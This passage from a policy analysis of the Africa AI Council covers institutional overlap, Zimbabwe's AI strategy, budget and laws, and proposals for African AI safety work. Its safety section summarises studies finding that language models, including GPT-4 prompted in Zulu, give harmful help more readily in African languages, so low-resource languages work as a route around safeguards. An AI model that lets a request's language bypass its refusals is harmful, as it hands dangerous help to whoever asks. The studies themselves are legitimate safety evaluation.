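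The community is also preparing an AI strategy for 2026 to 2031. The East African Science and Technology Commission leads the work, which is meant to align national efforts, according to EAC Germany's *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (2026). A concept note for a May workshop set out how the strategy should fit with the AU's, the Ugandan newspaper New Vision reported. The EAC has since validated the text, a step in which experts and interested groups confirm a draft before it goes to ministers, according to ITWeb Africa's *East Africa validates regional AI strategy*. Ministers had the draft by 17 November, Whitehead reported in *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026).

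The EAC has a legislative assembly and a court, so unlike Smart Africa, it could later turn parts of its strategy into binding law. The EAC also includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Tanzania, neither of which signed the Africa Declaration. Two of its members, Kenya and Rwanda, have ministers on the council and could carry proposals between the two bodies.

Six French-speaking West African countries have adopted a shared framework for governing AI. Niyel, an advocacy organisation, led the initiative and announced it on 6 July 2026 alongside the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva, as Whitehead reported in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (2026). An advocacy group cannot make law, so each country would presumably have to apply the framework through its own legislation. The council's governance group deals with the same subject and could study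 how well the framework works before proposing another.

The Africa Public Interest AI Council, the advisory body that others set up in October 2026, is easily confused by name with the Africa AI Council. Whitehead reported that its work will include the effects of AI policies on culture and democracy, with Kenya's 2027 election approaching. Its members include John-Allan Namu, a Kenyan investigative journalist. The Public Interest council could usefully criticise the Africa AI Council's recommendations, but only if Smart Africa publishes them.

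| Body | Members | Powers | Main overlap with the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | 55 states | Can adopt treaties and instruct its own agencies | Almost every subject |
| APET | Experts on an AU panel | Advises the AU, with the Assembly's recognition | Regulation and technical guidance |
| AU Advisory Group on AI | Representatives of regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks | Advises on peace, security and governance | Small; some governance questions |
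| ECA | 54 states | Research, advice and proposed indicators | Data and the tracking of progress |
| EAC | 8 states | Can make regional law; its AI strategy is still a draft | Infrastructure, data, investment and governance |
| Six-country framework | 6 francophone West African states | Probably depends on national laws | Governance |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | Includes a journalist | Advises governments | Data ownership, languages and governance |

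### Duplication or division of labour?

The plans these bodies have produced are the clearest sign that they may duplicate each other's work. AUDA-NEPAD had already produced a white paper and roadmap on AI when the Assembly asked the AU Commission for another roadmap in February 2026. ECA presented its own roadmap on 1 July, and the council adopted another a week later. ECA's covers digital policy as a whole, but the others deal mainly with AI. A Kenyan official would also have to read the EAC's strategy and Kenya's own.

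The number of proposed funds is a more serious problem. The signatories of the Africa Declaration promised one, the AU Peace and Security Council has asked for another, and the EAC wants its own. The African Development Bank plans to raise money separately. Some of these could merge, and the AU's fund may turn out to be the declaration's fund under another name. Until then, their organizers have to approach many of the same governments, banks and foundations. A donor could choose whichever fund has the easiest conditions, or use the confusion as a reason to wait.

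The AU's own members have complained about overlap among its institutions. In February 2026 the Executive Council asked for a report that would include options for rationalising AU structures with "overlapping and duplicative mandates" (African Union, *Decisions*, 2026). The request covered the AU's institutions in general, not AI in particular. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (2026), by Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa, warns that AI initiatives in different parts of the AU could fragment its policy. It calls for one governance framework for the whole AU, based on existing AU treaties such as the Malabo Convention. The paper does not discuss Smart Africa, but a council outside the AU's structure makes such coordination harder.

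There is also a reasonable case that the bodies do different jobs. The AU can write treaties and set a direction for all 55 member states. The EAC can make rules for neighbouring countries that trade with each other and share a widely spoken language. ECA can measure progress. The AU Advisory Group on AI handles military and security questions that are not on the list of subjects for the council's working groups. The Africa AI Council is unusual in putting ministers and senior company staff in the same small group, which should help with questions such as what a shared data centre would cost.

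Several of the organisations have tried to align their plans. The EAC has tied its draft to the AU strategy, and Smart Africa contributed to that strategy before it created the council. The UN Economic Commission for Africa's *ECA unveils the Africa 2035 digital implementation roadmap* (2026) presents the roadmap as a way to reduce fragmentation by sequencing existing policies. Another roadmap may add to the fragmentation, but a common set of indicators would be new and useful.

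The bodies have stated good intentions in separate documents, but these do not settle who does what. The evidence for a division of labour is fairly strong on security and on measuring progress, where one body has a clear specialism. It is weak on computing and investment, where the AU, the EAC and the council all have plans and none has agreed to leave the work to another. Duplicating data centres or funds would waste much more money than duplicating advice, which takes up officials' time.

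The AU is working on a framework that divides tasks among itself, the regional economic communities and its member states, and the Assembly wants to adopt it in January 2027. The Assembly did not list Smart Africa among the parties for the consultations, so the framework may not define the council's place. The AU Commission could settle part of the question sooner by giving the council a specific job in its AI roadmap, such as advising on how countries could buy computing power together. Mataboge is well placed to arrange this because her AU portfolio covers digital infrastructure and she co-chairs the committee that the council works under.

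## Zimbabwe's seat and how a recommendation becomes national policy

Zimbabwe spent the council's first year writing its own AI rules, so it is a useful example of what a recommendation would have to get through to become national policy. It has a national AI strategy and a data-protection law but no AI law, and its ICT ministry receives less than a tenth of the money it asks for.

### Mavetera's two posts

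Smart Africa named Tatenda Mavetera to the council in November 2025, but the Zimbabwean press mostly reported it in January. Skyz Metro FM's *Zimbabwe Secures Seat on Africa Artificial Intelligence Council* (2026) reported the appointment on 8 January. By then her ministry had posted a statement on X, and Bhebhe quotes it at length in *Zimbabwe secures seat on Africa AI Council*.

In its statement, the ministry said the seat put Zimbabwe in "a select group of seven ICT Ministers" and gave the country a stronger voice in digital policy. It treated the appointment as recognition for past work, mainly the AI strategy and the Agritech Blueprint, a Smart Africa plan for digital technology in farming that Zimbabwe led. These are all gains in standing, and the ministry named no grant, project or rule that Zimbabwe hoped to get from the council.

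The ministry also overstated the council's status by saying that it "brings together African Heads of State and Government", which could have led readers to think Mavetera had joined a group of national leaders. That description fits the Smart Africa Board, not the council.

Mavetera's second post may turn out to be more useful. In March 2026 she became chair of Smart Africa's Council of ICT Ministers, which oversees how member states carry out Smart Africa's projects, with Côte d'Ivoire as vice-chair. Zhakata's *Mavetera elected to lead Africa's ICT ministers* puts the vote on a Tuesday shortly before a letter of congratulation from Koné dated 27 March. The date given elsewhere, 24 March, was a Tuesday in 2026 and a Monday in 2025, so the vote was in 2026. Mavetera can therefore help the Africa AI Council write a recommendation and later chair the ministers who would have to act on it.

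### The strategy, the charter and the law

Zimbabwe's Cabinet approved a report on the country's readiness for AI in June 2025, according to Made's *Govt unveils national AI strategy*. Officials then held consultations in Harare, Bulawayo and Masvingo, and the Cabinet approved the National AI Strategy that October. Zimbabwe Now's *Govt Launches National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* dates the announcement to 14 October. The ministry's statement about Mavetera's seat gives the month as November, apparently by mistake. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the strategy on 13 March 2026.

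The OECD's summary of the *Zimbabwe National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2026–2030* (2026) lists six pillars: talent, infrastructure, the use of AI in public services and industry, governance, research, and international cooperation. Mavetera's ministry leads the work. The strategy also provides for a National AI Council, a domestic body with no connection to the Africa AI Council, and an office to run the programme day to day. ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe unveils five-year strategy for AI innovation* also mentions a National AI and Data Platform, which would supply datasets from across the country.

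Zimbabwe's AI strategy is not law because only the Cabinet has approved it. Tashinga Magaya, who runs an AI compliance firm in Harare, explains in African Law Matters' *Strategy Without Statute* that the Constitution gives the power to make law to the Legislature, meaning Parliament and the President. The strategy therefore creates no legal duties, so a citizen cannot sue under it and a regulator cannot fine anyone for ignoring it.

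Zimbabwe's Cyber and Data Protection Act, in force since March 2022, already applies to some uses of AI. POTRAZ, the telecoms regulator, enforces it as the country's data-protection authority. A 2024 regulation added a licensing system and required organisations to appoint data protection officers by December 2024. The Act's provisions on automated decisions cover, for example, a bank that lets software refuse a loan. Magaya thinks many organisations don't realise this, and notes that POTRAZ has taken few public enforcement actions.

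The strategy proposes an AI regulator, the National Digital Regulatory Committee, but does not establish it. In June 2026 Mavetera said that her officials were completing its terms of reference and would appoint members soon, as Chuma reported in *National AI Charter set for rollout as Government accelerates digital transformation*. No members seem to have been announced by early December. The committee also has no basis in an Act of Parliament. Magaya wants a bill within a year, though she points out that the European Union took about four and a half years to go from a discussion paper to an AI Act in force.

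At the same June meeting, Mavetera said that a National AI Charter was final and would appear within two weeks, but it took five months. The Zimbabwe Mail's *Zimbabwe Cabinet Approves National Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2026) reported the approval on 17 November. The charter sets ethical rules and provides for oversight and a complaints process, according to Telecompaper's *Zimbabwean cabinet approves charter to establish ethical rules for AI*. The information minister, Zhemu Soda, said it introduces binding commitments. By Magaya's reasoning the charter cannot bind private companies, so Soda probably meant commitments for the government itself. *Zimbabwe Orders Every Ministry to Appoint AI Officer* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that every ministry and agency must name an AI liaison officer and write an implementation plan, which fits that reading.

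Wanyama, writing for CIPESA, an African digital policy organisation, finds that Zimbabwe's strategy fits the AU Continental AI Strategy well but is weak on privacy, bias and the surveillance technology in the country's "smart city" projects. He also cites Zimbabwe's score of zero in a 2024 index of responsible AI governance. That score predates both the strategy and the charter, so it is a baseline.

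### Who holds the money

For 2026, Mavetera's ministry requested 10.7 billion in Zimbabwe Gold (ZiG), the national currency, and the Treasury first offered ZiG644 million. Of that offer, 65% was to go to arrears, according to NewsDay's *ICT ministry under-funding stirs debate in Parly*. The government later raised the allocation to ZiG763.5 million, but by the end of September 2026 the Treasury had released only 45% of it, and the ministry had spent about three-quarters of what it received. "An allocation that has not been released cannot pay a supplier," Mavetera told a budget seminar in October, according to allAfrica. She conceded that her ministry's purchasing also had to improve.

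The proposed 2027 allocation for the ICT ministry was ZiG1.03 billion (roughly $40 million), about 8% of its request. In November the finance ministry published a separate ZiG45 billion infrastructure programme, with ZiG1.1 billion for ICT and ZiG21 billion for transport, as Matabvu (2026) reported in *2027 Budget allocates US$1,7bn to infrastructure development*. That ICT figure covers construction projects, so it doesn't show what the ICT ministry finally received.

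Mthuli Ncube, the finance minister, disputes the complaint of neglect. At the seminar on the 2026 budget, he said that four institutions share the government's ICT money and that the Office of the President and Cabinet has three times as much as the ICT ministry. He blamed poor coordination and duplication. According to Vambe, he also asked Parliament at the seminar to support a new budget line for AI infrastructure. If Ncube's figures are right, the minister with the council seat controls only a small share of the money needed to carry out a recommendation.

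### An illustration: sharing farm data

In a hypothetical case, the council recommends that African governments share farm data (soil surveys, photographs of crop diseases, harvest records) in a common format so that developers can train AI tools on data from several countries. The table shows the route this recommendation would probably take through the Zimbabwean government, inferred from the country's laws and from how the strategy and charter progressed.

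| Step | What would happen | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| ICT ministry | Officials turn the recommendation into a Zimbabwean proposal | Mavetera, by leaving it out of the ministry's plans |
| Agriculture ministry | It agrees to release its records | Its minister or senior officials |
| POTRAZ | It checks whether the records identify individual farmers | POTRAZ, by objecting on data-protection grounds |
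| Cabinet | Ministers adopt the proposal as policy | The President or the Cabinet, by rejecting or postponing it |
| Parliament | It passes a law, if the proposal needs one | Parliament, by voting it down, or the President, by refusing assent |
| Budget | The Treasury proposes money and Parliament approves it | Either of them, and the Treasury again if it releases the money late |
| Delivery | Ministries clean, publish and update the data | Officials, by not doing the work |

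The steps needed depend on the data. Soil maps don't identify anyone, so the agriculture ministry could probably publish them with Cabinet approval, or perhaps without it. Harvest records with farmers' names or phone numbers would involve POTRAZ. To make seed companies or mobile operators hand over their data, the government would need legal authority. A regulation under the existing Act, like the 2024 one, would be quicker than a bill, if the Act allows it. Otherwise the ministry would need a bill.

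Delay is probably a bigger danger than outright refusal. The charter took five months longer than the minister had promised, even though it needed no new law and had her public support. A farm-data project would also need staff and storage every year, from a ministry that had received less than half of its allocation by the end of September. Parliament has some influence even without a bill, because its ICT committee questions Mavetera on her spending. The committee has asked the government to put ICT budgeting in one place. If that happened, the council's members would at least know whom to persuade.

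The new AI liaison officers could help with the second step. If the agriculture ministry appoints someone who knows what data it holds, the ICT ministry would have someone to call. An officer who takes on the job as an extra duty, with no budget, will be less useful.

### What the seat adds when nothing is binding

Zimbabwe would be free to ignore the recommendation because the council only advises. Neither a recommendation from the council's 15 advisers nor a strategy approved by Zimbabwe's own Cabinet can bind a company. Mavetera and the other six ministers could each support a recommendation in Geneva and then drop it at home without any formal penalty.

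A seat still has some value, because Mavetera presumably knows what is in the council's two-year roadmap, which other governments may not have seen. Zimbabwe's ministries must now write their AI plans, and she can steer them towards work the council intends to support. The head start may be short, though, because as chair of the Council of ICT Ministers she has good reason to brief the countries without a seat.

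She can also influence the wording. In the farm-data example, "share" could mean that each country publishes its records for anyone to download, or that approved researchers analyse them on computers inside the country. Zimbabwe's strategy has "computational sovereignty" in the title of one of its pillars and favours local data storage, so Mavetera would probably argue for the second meaning. A minister who first saw the text after the council had agreed on it could only accept it, reject it or ask for an exception.

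The contacts may matter most to a poor ministry. The seat brings Mavetera together with senior people from the Gates Foundation, Google, Microsoft and Orange, and her ministry already relies heavily on partners. In 2026 it trained 9,000 people in digital skills, while its partners reached another 135,000. She has warned that such help has limits, because someone has to keep paying for the electricity, internet subscriptions and repairs that donated equipment needs. No grant or project for Zimbabwe appears to have come through the council.

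### How many countries joined earlier schemes

Smart Africa's older voluntary schemes give a rough idea of how many governments might follow the council's advice. The table compares participation in each scheme with the alliance's total membership of 42 in November 2025.

| Scheme | Countries taking part | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Africa Blueprint | No published count of adopters | Unknown |
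| Smart Africa Trust Alliance | 6 signatories | 14% |
| Smart Africa Digital Xchange | 3 (Benin, Ghana, Rwanda) | 7% |

The Blueprint is the closest parallel to the council's work. Smart Africa published it in 2021, with South Africa as the lead country, to guide governments writing AI strategies. Many African governments have since written one, but it is hard to know how much the Blueprint influenced them. The OECD's summary of Zimbabwe's strategy credits the national consultations and an assessment by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, but does not mention the Blueprint. A summary could easily leave it out, so this is weak evidence. South Africa's experience is more telling. Five years after leading the work, it had produced a draft policy, withdrawn it over the invented references and appointed an expert panel to help review it. One panel member comes from the state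 research council CSIR.

The other two schemes concern digital identity. In about 2023, six countries signed the Trust Alliance's declaration, which said they intended to cooperate on personal data and make their identity systems work together. Smart Africa had fewer members then, so the share was somewhat higher than 14%. The Digital Xchange, which Smart Africa unveiled in Conakry in November 2025, is meant to let a business in one country check the identity of a customer in another. Biometric Update reported the unveiling, but that does not show that anyone is using the system.

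These low numbers don't prove that the schemes failed. Connecting national identity systems is difficult and expensive, so it makes sense to start with a few willing countries, and the Xchange was only a year old in late 2026. Even so, if the council recommends that governments connect systems or change laws, perhaps three to six are likely to adopt the recommendation early. Many more could adopt one that only involves publishing soil maps.

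### Rwanda and Benin

Rwanda, which has a seat on the council, is further along on AI than Zimbabwe. The AU counted it among the countries with an AI strategy in 2024, before Zimbabwe had finished its readiness assessment. Rwanda also hosts Smart Africa, takes part in the identity exchange, and has a $7.5 million agreement with the Gates Foundation for an AI hub, equal to about a fifth of the 2027 allocation proposed for Zimbabwe's ICT ministry. It had most of these advantages before the council had any members.

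Benin has no minister on the council, but it was also on the AU's 2024 list, and ITWeb Africa's *Zimbabwe cabinet greenlights AI strategy* lists it among the countries Zimbabwe was joining in October 2025. Benin belongs to the identity exchange, as does Ghana, which has no minister on the council either. In July 2026 Benin also joined the GSMA's language-model project. A government can evidently make progress on AI and enter cross-border projects without a seat. The comparison is weak evidence about the council's effect, though, because the council only adopted a work plan that same July. A fairer test would be whether Zimbabwe adopts the council's first recommendations sooner than Benin does.

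## AI safety and Africa's voice in international talks

None of the council's six working groups deals mainly with AI safety, meaning the prevention of harm from AI systems. Joanna Wiaterek, Cecil Abungu and Chinasa T. Okolo had proposed a safety group in their May 2025 policy brief for Brookings, six months before the Board established the council. They also wanted the council to speak for Africa in international talks on AI, where they thought the continent had too little influence.

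### The Brookings proposals

The three authors expect advanced AI to harm Africa more than other regions, mostly because African countries are less prepared. Language models work less well in African languages, so they give African users more false answers, and people can get around their safeguards more easily. Criminals and hostile groups would also have an advantage in countries with few AI specialists. The authors fear that the countries leading in AI will neglect safeguards as they compete, and that African governments will miss warnings shared at meetings where they are absent.

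Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI models, in November 2024. The brief is therefore incorrect in describing Africa as excluded from the network's discussions. But one member can hardly speak for 55 countries, so there is still a case for a common African position.

The brief also mentions much worse possibilities, including human extinction. Extinction would affect everyone, so the claim of disproportionate harm depends on lesser dangers such as manipulated elections, more damaging wars and economic losses.

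The paper asked the council to set up a temporary working group on safety and security, made up of African experts already in the field. The group would work out a common African position on AI risks, advise the council and represent it at international meetings. The council would host the group but leave it free to work with other organisations.

The paper also proposed a permanent regional task force to test whether AI models used in Africa meet safety standards and to study how risks appear in particular countries, so that governments have evidence for their laws. A country can take two years or more to build a national body for this work. According to the paper, a shared task force could start sooner and use fewer resources. Once countries had their own safety units, the task force would become a forum where they exchange results. The paper suggested building on existing centres such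 as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute, but left the choice of host open.

The council could create the working group itself but could only recommend the task force, which would need staff and a yearly budget from governments or donors. The brief calls for the council to "prescribe" the task force, which is more than its advisory mandate allows.

### Whether the council has taken them up

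Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) soon made similar requests in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, calling for an African AI safety institute, a yearly AU forum on the subject, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. They reported that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The paper's 25 authors include Wiaterek, Abungu and a researcher from Qhala, so it is not independent support for the Brookings brief. It does show that people close to the council's planning knew of the idea before Smart Africa chose the members.

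The council still had the same six groups in December 2026, according to Africapreneurs. Safety fits most naturally in the governance group, whose subjects include regulation and standards, because a required test for AI models is a kind of standard. There is no public sign that the group has taken up either proposal, but its priorities and the council's two-year roadmap are not public and could include safety work.

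The Council could also work on a narrow safety question without creating a seventh group. Its governance group could ask the AI Leaders Collective for help with, for example, how a country that builds no large models can test the ones it buys.

A new centre for AI safety standards in Eswatini aims to protect consumers, help African businesses use AI responsibly and reduce their dependence on assessments from abroad, according to Omelo in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The centre could eventually do some of the testing that Brookings wanted the task force to do, but it has no known link to the council.

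### How safe are models in African languages?

The brief's most striking example is GPT-4, which gave advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu. The example is dated, since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and newer models have long since replaced it. More recent studies find that the problem persists, but that its size depends heavily on the model.

The largest of these comparisons is *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which has about 2,000 prompts for each of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Shona, Swahili and Zulu. An AI model drafted realistic situations from the countries where people speak these languages, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers labelled the requests and corrected the translations. The researchers then gave a selection of models the same requests in English and in the African languages. Another AI model scored the answers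 out of 100 for how well they handled safety and for language quality.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, downloadable) | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Tiny Aya Global (Cohere, downloadable) | 79.6 | 49.0 | 35.2 |
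| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, downloadable) | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

The best commercial model, made by OpenAI, was almost as safe in African languages as in English, while the small downloadable models did far worse. GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored the answers, is also an OpenAI model and might be biased towards it, though the researchers had people check a sample of the scores. Llama 3.1, one of the small models, is from 2024, so its result doesn't represent the newest ones.

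A model can get a low safety score without helping with anything harmful. Azime and colleagues found many answers that were too garbled or incomplete to help anyone, whether the request was harmful or not. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but 96.2% of the refusals were of low quality. The model was also unhelpful on about three-quarters of the harmless requests, mostly because it didn't understand Hausa well enough to do anything. As such a model improves at Hausa, it could start to answer harmful requests too, unless its developers also train it to refuse them in Hausa.

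A smaller study, *LSR* (Faruna, January 2026), found a larger gap in a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but only 35% to 55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. The study used only 14 requests per language, so a single answer changes the rate by seven percentage points. The English requests were also worded more directly than the others, and the software that counted refusals looked mainly for English phrases, so it may have missed refusals in the other languages. The result justifies a larger test, but it is not a reliable estimate of the gap.

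Developers often add a separate filter that blocks harmful requests before the main model answers. These filters also tend to work best in English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found this in every family of filters it tested, and warns that English scores give a misleading impression of safety in other languages.

The evidence on accuracy supports the brief more consistently. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages on seven tasks. Google's downloadable Gemma 2 27B averaged 80.6 in English and 43.5 in the African languages. Both are older models. *The Token Tax* (2025), which covered 16 African languages, also found a gap, but it was narrower for models that reason step by step before they answer.

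Making a model bigger does not necessarily solve the problem. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared different sizes of Qwen2.5, a downloadable Chinese model. Between the smallest and the largest, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 82% in English, but only from 30% to 39% in African languages.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo were therefore right that African users get less accurate and often less safe answers, but the Zulu example suggests that every leading model has this problem to the same degree. The risk is greatest with small models that anyone can download and run cheaply. Koné says that African start-ups download foreign models, and many of them probably choose small ones because computing power is so expensive.

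None of these studies tests the brief's claims about elections, conflict or economic harm. Segun and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments during Ghana's last presidential election campaign. This shows an attempt to influence voters, but not that it changed any votes.

Some of the language problems can be reduced with few resources. Azime and colleagues used their prompts to train a safety filter that performed about as well as filters up to 30 times its size. With extra training, one small model also got better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages, and its score on a standard measure rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Many of the researchers belong to Masakhane, the African-language research network behind the hub that council member Chenai Chair directs, so the council could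 probably get expert advice on such tests easily.

### The case for access first

The council has good reasons to put infrastructure, skills and investment ahead of safety. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (2026), by Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment, reports that only 36% of Africans use the internet and only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. Only 5% of the continent's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. A minister with little money could reasonably decide that power lines, internet connections and training would do more good than testing models that most citizens have never used.

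Language also makes AI more expensive for Africans. Many AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared how many tokens the same text needs in different languages. With one of OpenAI's systems for splitting text, Swahili needs about 1.5 times as many as English, Zulu 2.3 times and Amharic 7.4 times. An Amharic speaker may therefore pay more for answers that are also less accurate. Companies can reduce this cost, since Google's Gemma 4 needs only 2.5 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English.

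Some people who work on AI safety agree with much of the argument for access. Okolo, who co-wrote the brief, spoke at a discussion of safe AI for Africa during the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) reports her view that hospitals, pay for teachers and reliable electricity would solve many problems better than AI. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said at the same event that some scientists should study AI systems that escape human control, but that the urgent dangers for Africa are to democracy, social harmony and people's ability to make their own choices.

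But AI can harm people who don't use it. A government may use faulty software to decide who receives a benefit, and false videos can affect an election even for voters who never see them. Many Africans are also already online. Thigo said governments are under pressure to adopt AI because young people use it so much. Waiting until most of the continent has access would leave these users with weak protection for years.

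The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* argues for safety on commercial grounds, because countries without suitable standards could be shut out of foreign markets. This risk matters to a Kenyan company that wants to sell a medical tool in Europe, where AI rules are strict, but less to a Lagos company whose customers are all Nigerian. Most African AI companies probably start by selling in their own countries.

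How much safety conflicts with growth depends on which safety measure the council chooses. A permanent task force would need salaries every year, and that money could pay for training or computing instead. Testing a model before a government buys it costs far less than a data centre. Thigo suggested putting safety tests and audits into purchasing rules, since companies want African customers and this gives governments bargaining power. The council could begin with the MeetKai pilot, which it is supposed to oversee, and ask for safety results in each country's languages before any ministry opens the service to the public. A small team inside the governance group could write those conditions while the decision on a task force waits for a donor.

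### Few leaders at the India summit

African governments had a limited presence at the India AI Impact Summit. Lillian Nalwoga, writing for CIPESA, counted only two African heads of state, the leaders of Mauritius and Seychelles. Egypt, Kenya, Rwanda and Togo sent ministers. She found that organisers largely sidelined African academics, companies and civil society groups, although Rwanda had co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital.

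Nalwoga also wrote that 92 countries attended the summit and only 11 African countries endorsed its declaration. The figure of 92 is probably closer to the number of endorsements than to the attendance. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* reported that about 118 countries took part and that 88 countries and organisations had endorsed the text. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the number of endorsements at 91. Eleven would be about an eighth of the endorsements, while African countries make up more than a quarter of the UN's member states.

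A small number of signatures is weaker evidence of exclusion than a small number of speakers, because a government may decline to sign a declaration it disagrees with. Nalwoga acknowledges that the summit's agenda may not have matched African priorities. The summit did address one long-standing African complaint through a commitment for companies and governments to develop data and tests for under-represented languages, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

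The council seems to have played no part in the summit. Rwanda, Kenya and Togo all have ministers on it, but there is no report that anyone presented a position on its behalf. The council had first met, by video, less than four weeks earlier, so it is unlikely to have agreed on one. Nalwoga names weak coordination and a shortage of travel money among the causes of Africa's low profile. The council could help with coordination, and the companies whose employees sit on it could pay for travel, but a minister who accepted their money would be open to Okolo's criticism of corporate influence.

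### Geneva in July

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The council met in Geneva the same week, but the Algerian ministry's account of that meeting covers only the council's own plans and committees. The council does not appear to have made a joint African proposal to the Dialogue.

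After consulting researchers, officials and companies, the African Observatory on Responsible AI asked the UN for a fund for computing power in poorer countries, firm limits based on human rights, and travel money for participants who could not afford to attend. It said grassroots groups, speakers of less-supported languages and data workers were poorly represented in global discussions. It also encouraged states to submit regional positions, the kind of work Brookings wanted the council's safety group to do.

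The observatory recommended investment in "what is already working on the continent, such as the Smart Africa AI Council". That description was generous, because the council adopted its work plan only during the Geneva week, after the call for submissions. The observatory seems to have valued the council mainly for bringing governments, companies and civil society together. The recommendation is still useful to the council because it shows that African experts outside Smart Africa would accept the council as a channel for their views.

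The ITU says the Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. Five months is enough time to agree on a short position, particularly where African governments already agree, such as on tests in African languages and access to computing.

### Kagame's commission and Marivate's panel

Paul Kagame also became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. The ITU launched the commission to suggest practical ways to make AI more useful and trustworthy. The other co-chair is Marc Benioff, head of the American software company Salesforce. The commissioners meet once a year, according to the commission, and have no power over governments. At the launch, Kagame said their mission was to make sure AI "does not widen existing divisions".

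Africa holds eight seats on the commission, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Africa Takes Eight Seats on New AI for Good Global Commission*. The list of 44 founding members published by ITEdgeNews supports that number only on a broad definition. Six members represent African governments, the AU or an African company:

- Kagame
- Lerato Mataboge of the AU
- Ralph Mupita of MTN
- the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo

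The other two are presumably Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Nigerian head of the World Trade Organization, and Khaled El-Enany, the Egyptian head of UNESCO, whose jobs require them to serve all member countries. Eight of the 44 seats is about 18%, the same as Africa's share of the world's population, but without these two the share is about 14%.

Two of the council's ministers, Bosun Tijani and Cina Lawson, are on the commission, but they sit there as ministers of Nigeria and Togo. Kagame is not a council member. The appointments show that the ITU takes these politicians seriously, but not that the council won Africa any seats, since all three were prominent in digital policy before the council existed.

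Vukosi Marivate's seat on the UN's scientific panel on AI is also a personal appointment. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI for governments without telling them what to do. IDRC's *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel* lists him alongside Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso. It describes him as the head of a language laboratory at the University of Pretoria and does not mention the council. Okolo said at the India summit that African representation on the panel was stronger than expected.

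| International body or event | African participation | What the council itself did |
|---|---|---|
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Two heads of state, ministers from four countries, and experts at side events | Nothing known |
| UN Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Proposals from African experts, among others | Met in Geneva that week; no joint proposal known |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Kagame as co-chair; six to eight seats | Nothing known; two of its ministers are commissioners |
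| UN scientific panel | Includes Marivate, Nakatumba-Nabende and Bissyandé | Nothing known; Marivate is on both |

The panel may matter most for safety. Its first report, presented at the Dialogue, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, IISD reported. Marivate can explain those findings to the council's ministers without waiting for a safety group, and he can tell the panel what African governments still need to know. He would have to keep the two roles separate, because the panel is supposed to give independent scientific advice and the council includes politicians and companies with a stake in its findings.

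The commission is a more direct route for the council's recommendations. Munga sees a chance for its African members to coordinate around shared priorities, and she points them to the AU strategy and the Africa Declaration. She does not mention the council, which had published no recommendations for her to use. She warns that the commission's predecessor, which worked on broadband, issued more than 70 recommendations in 15 years and still missed several of its main targets.

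Google, Microsoft and Orange have people on both the council and the commission. If the council asked the commission to support cheaper computing for African researchers, those companies could agree to it in both bodies and then provide the computing. They would also have a say in both bodies on any proposal for independent safety tests of their own products.
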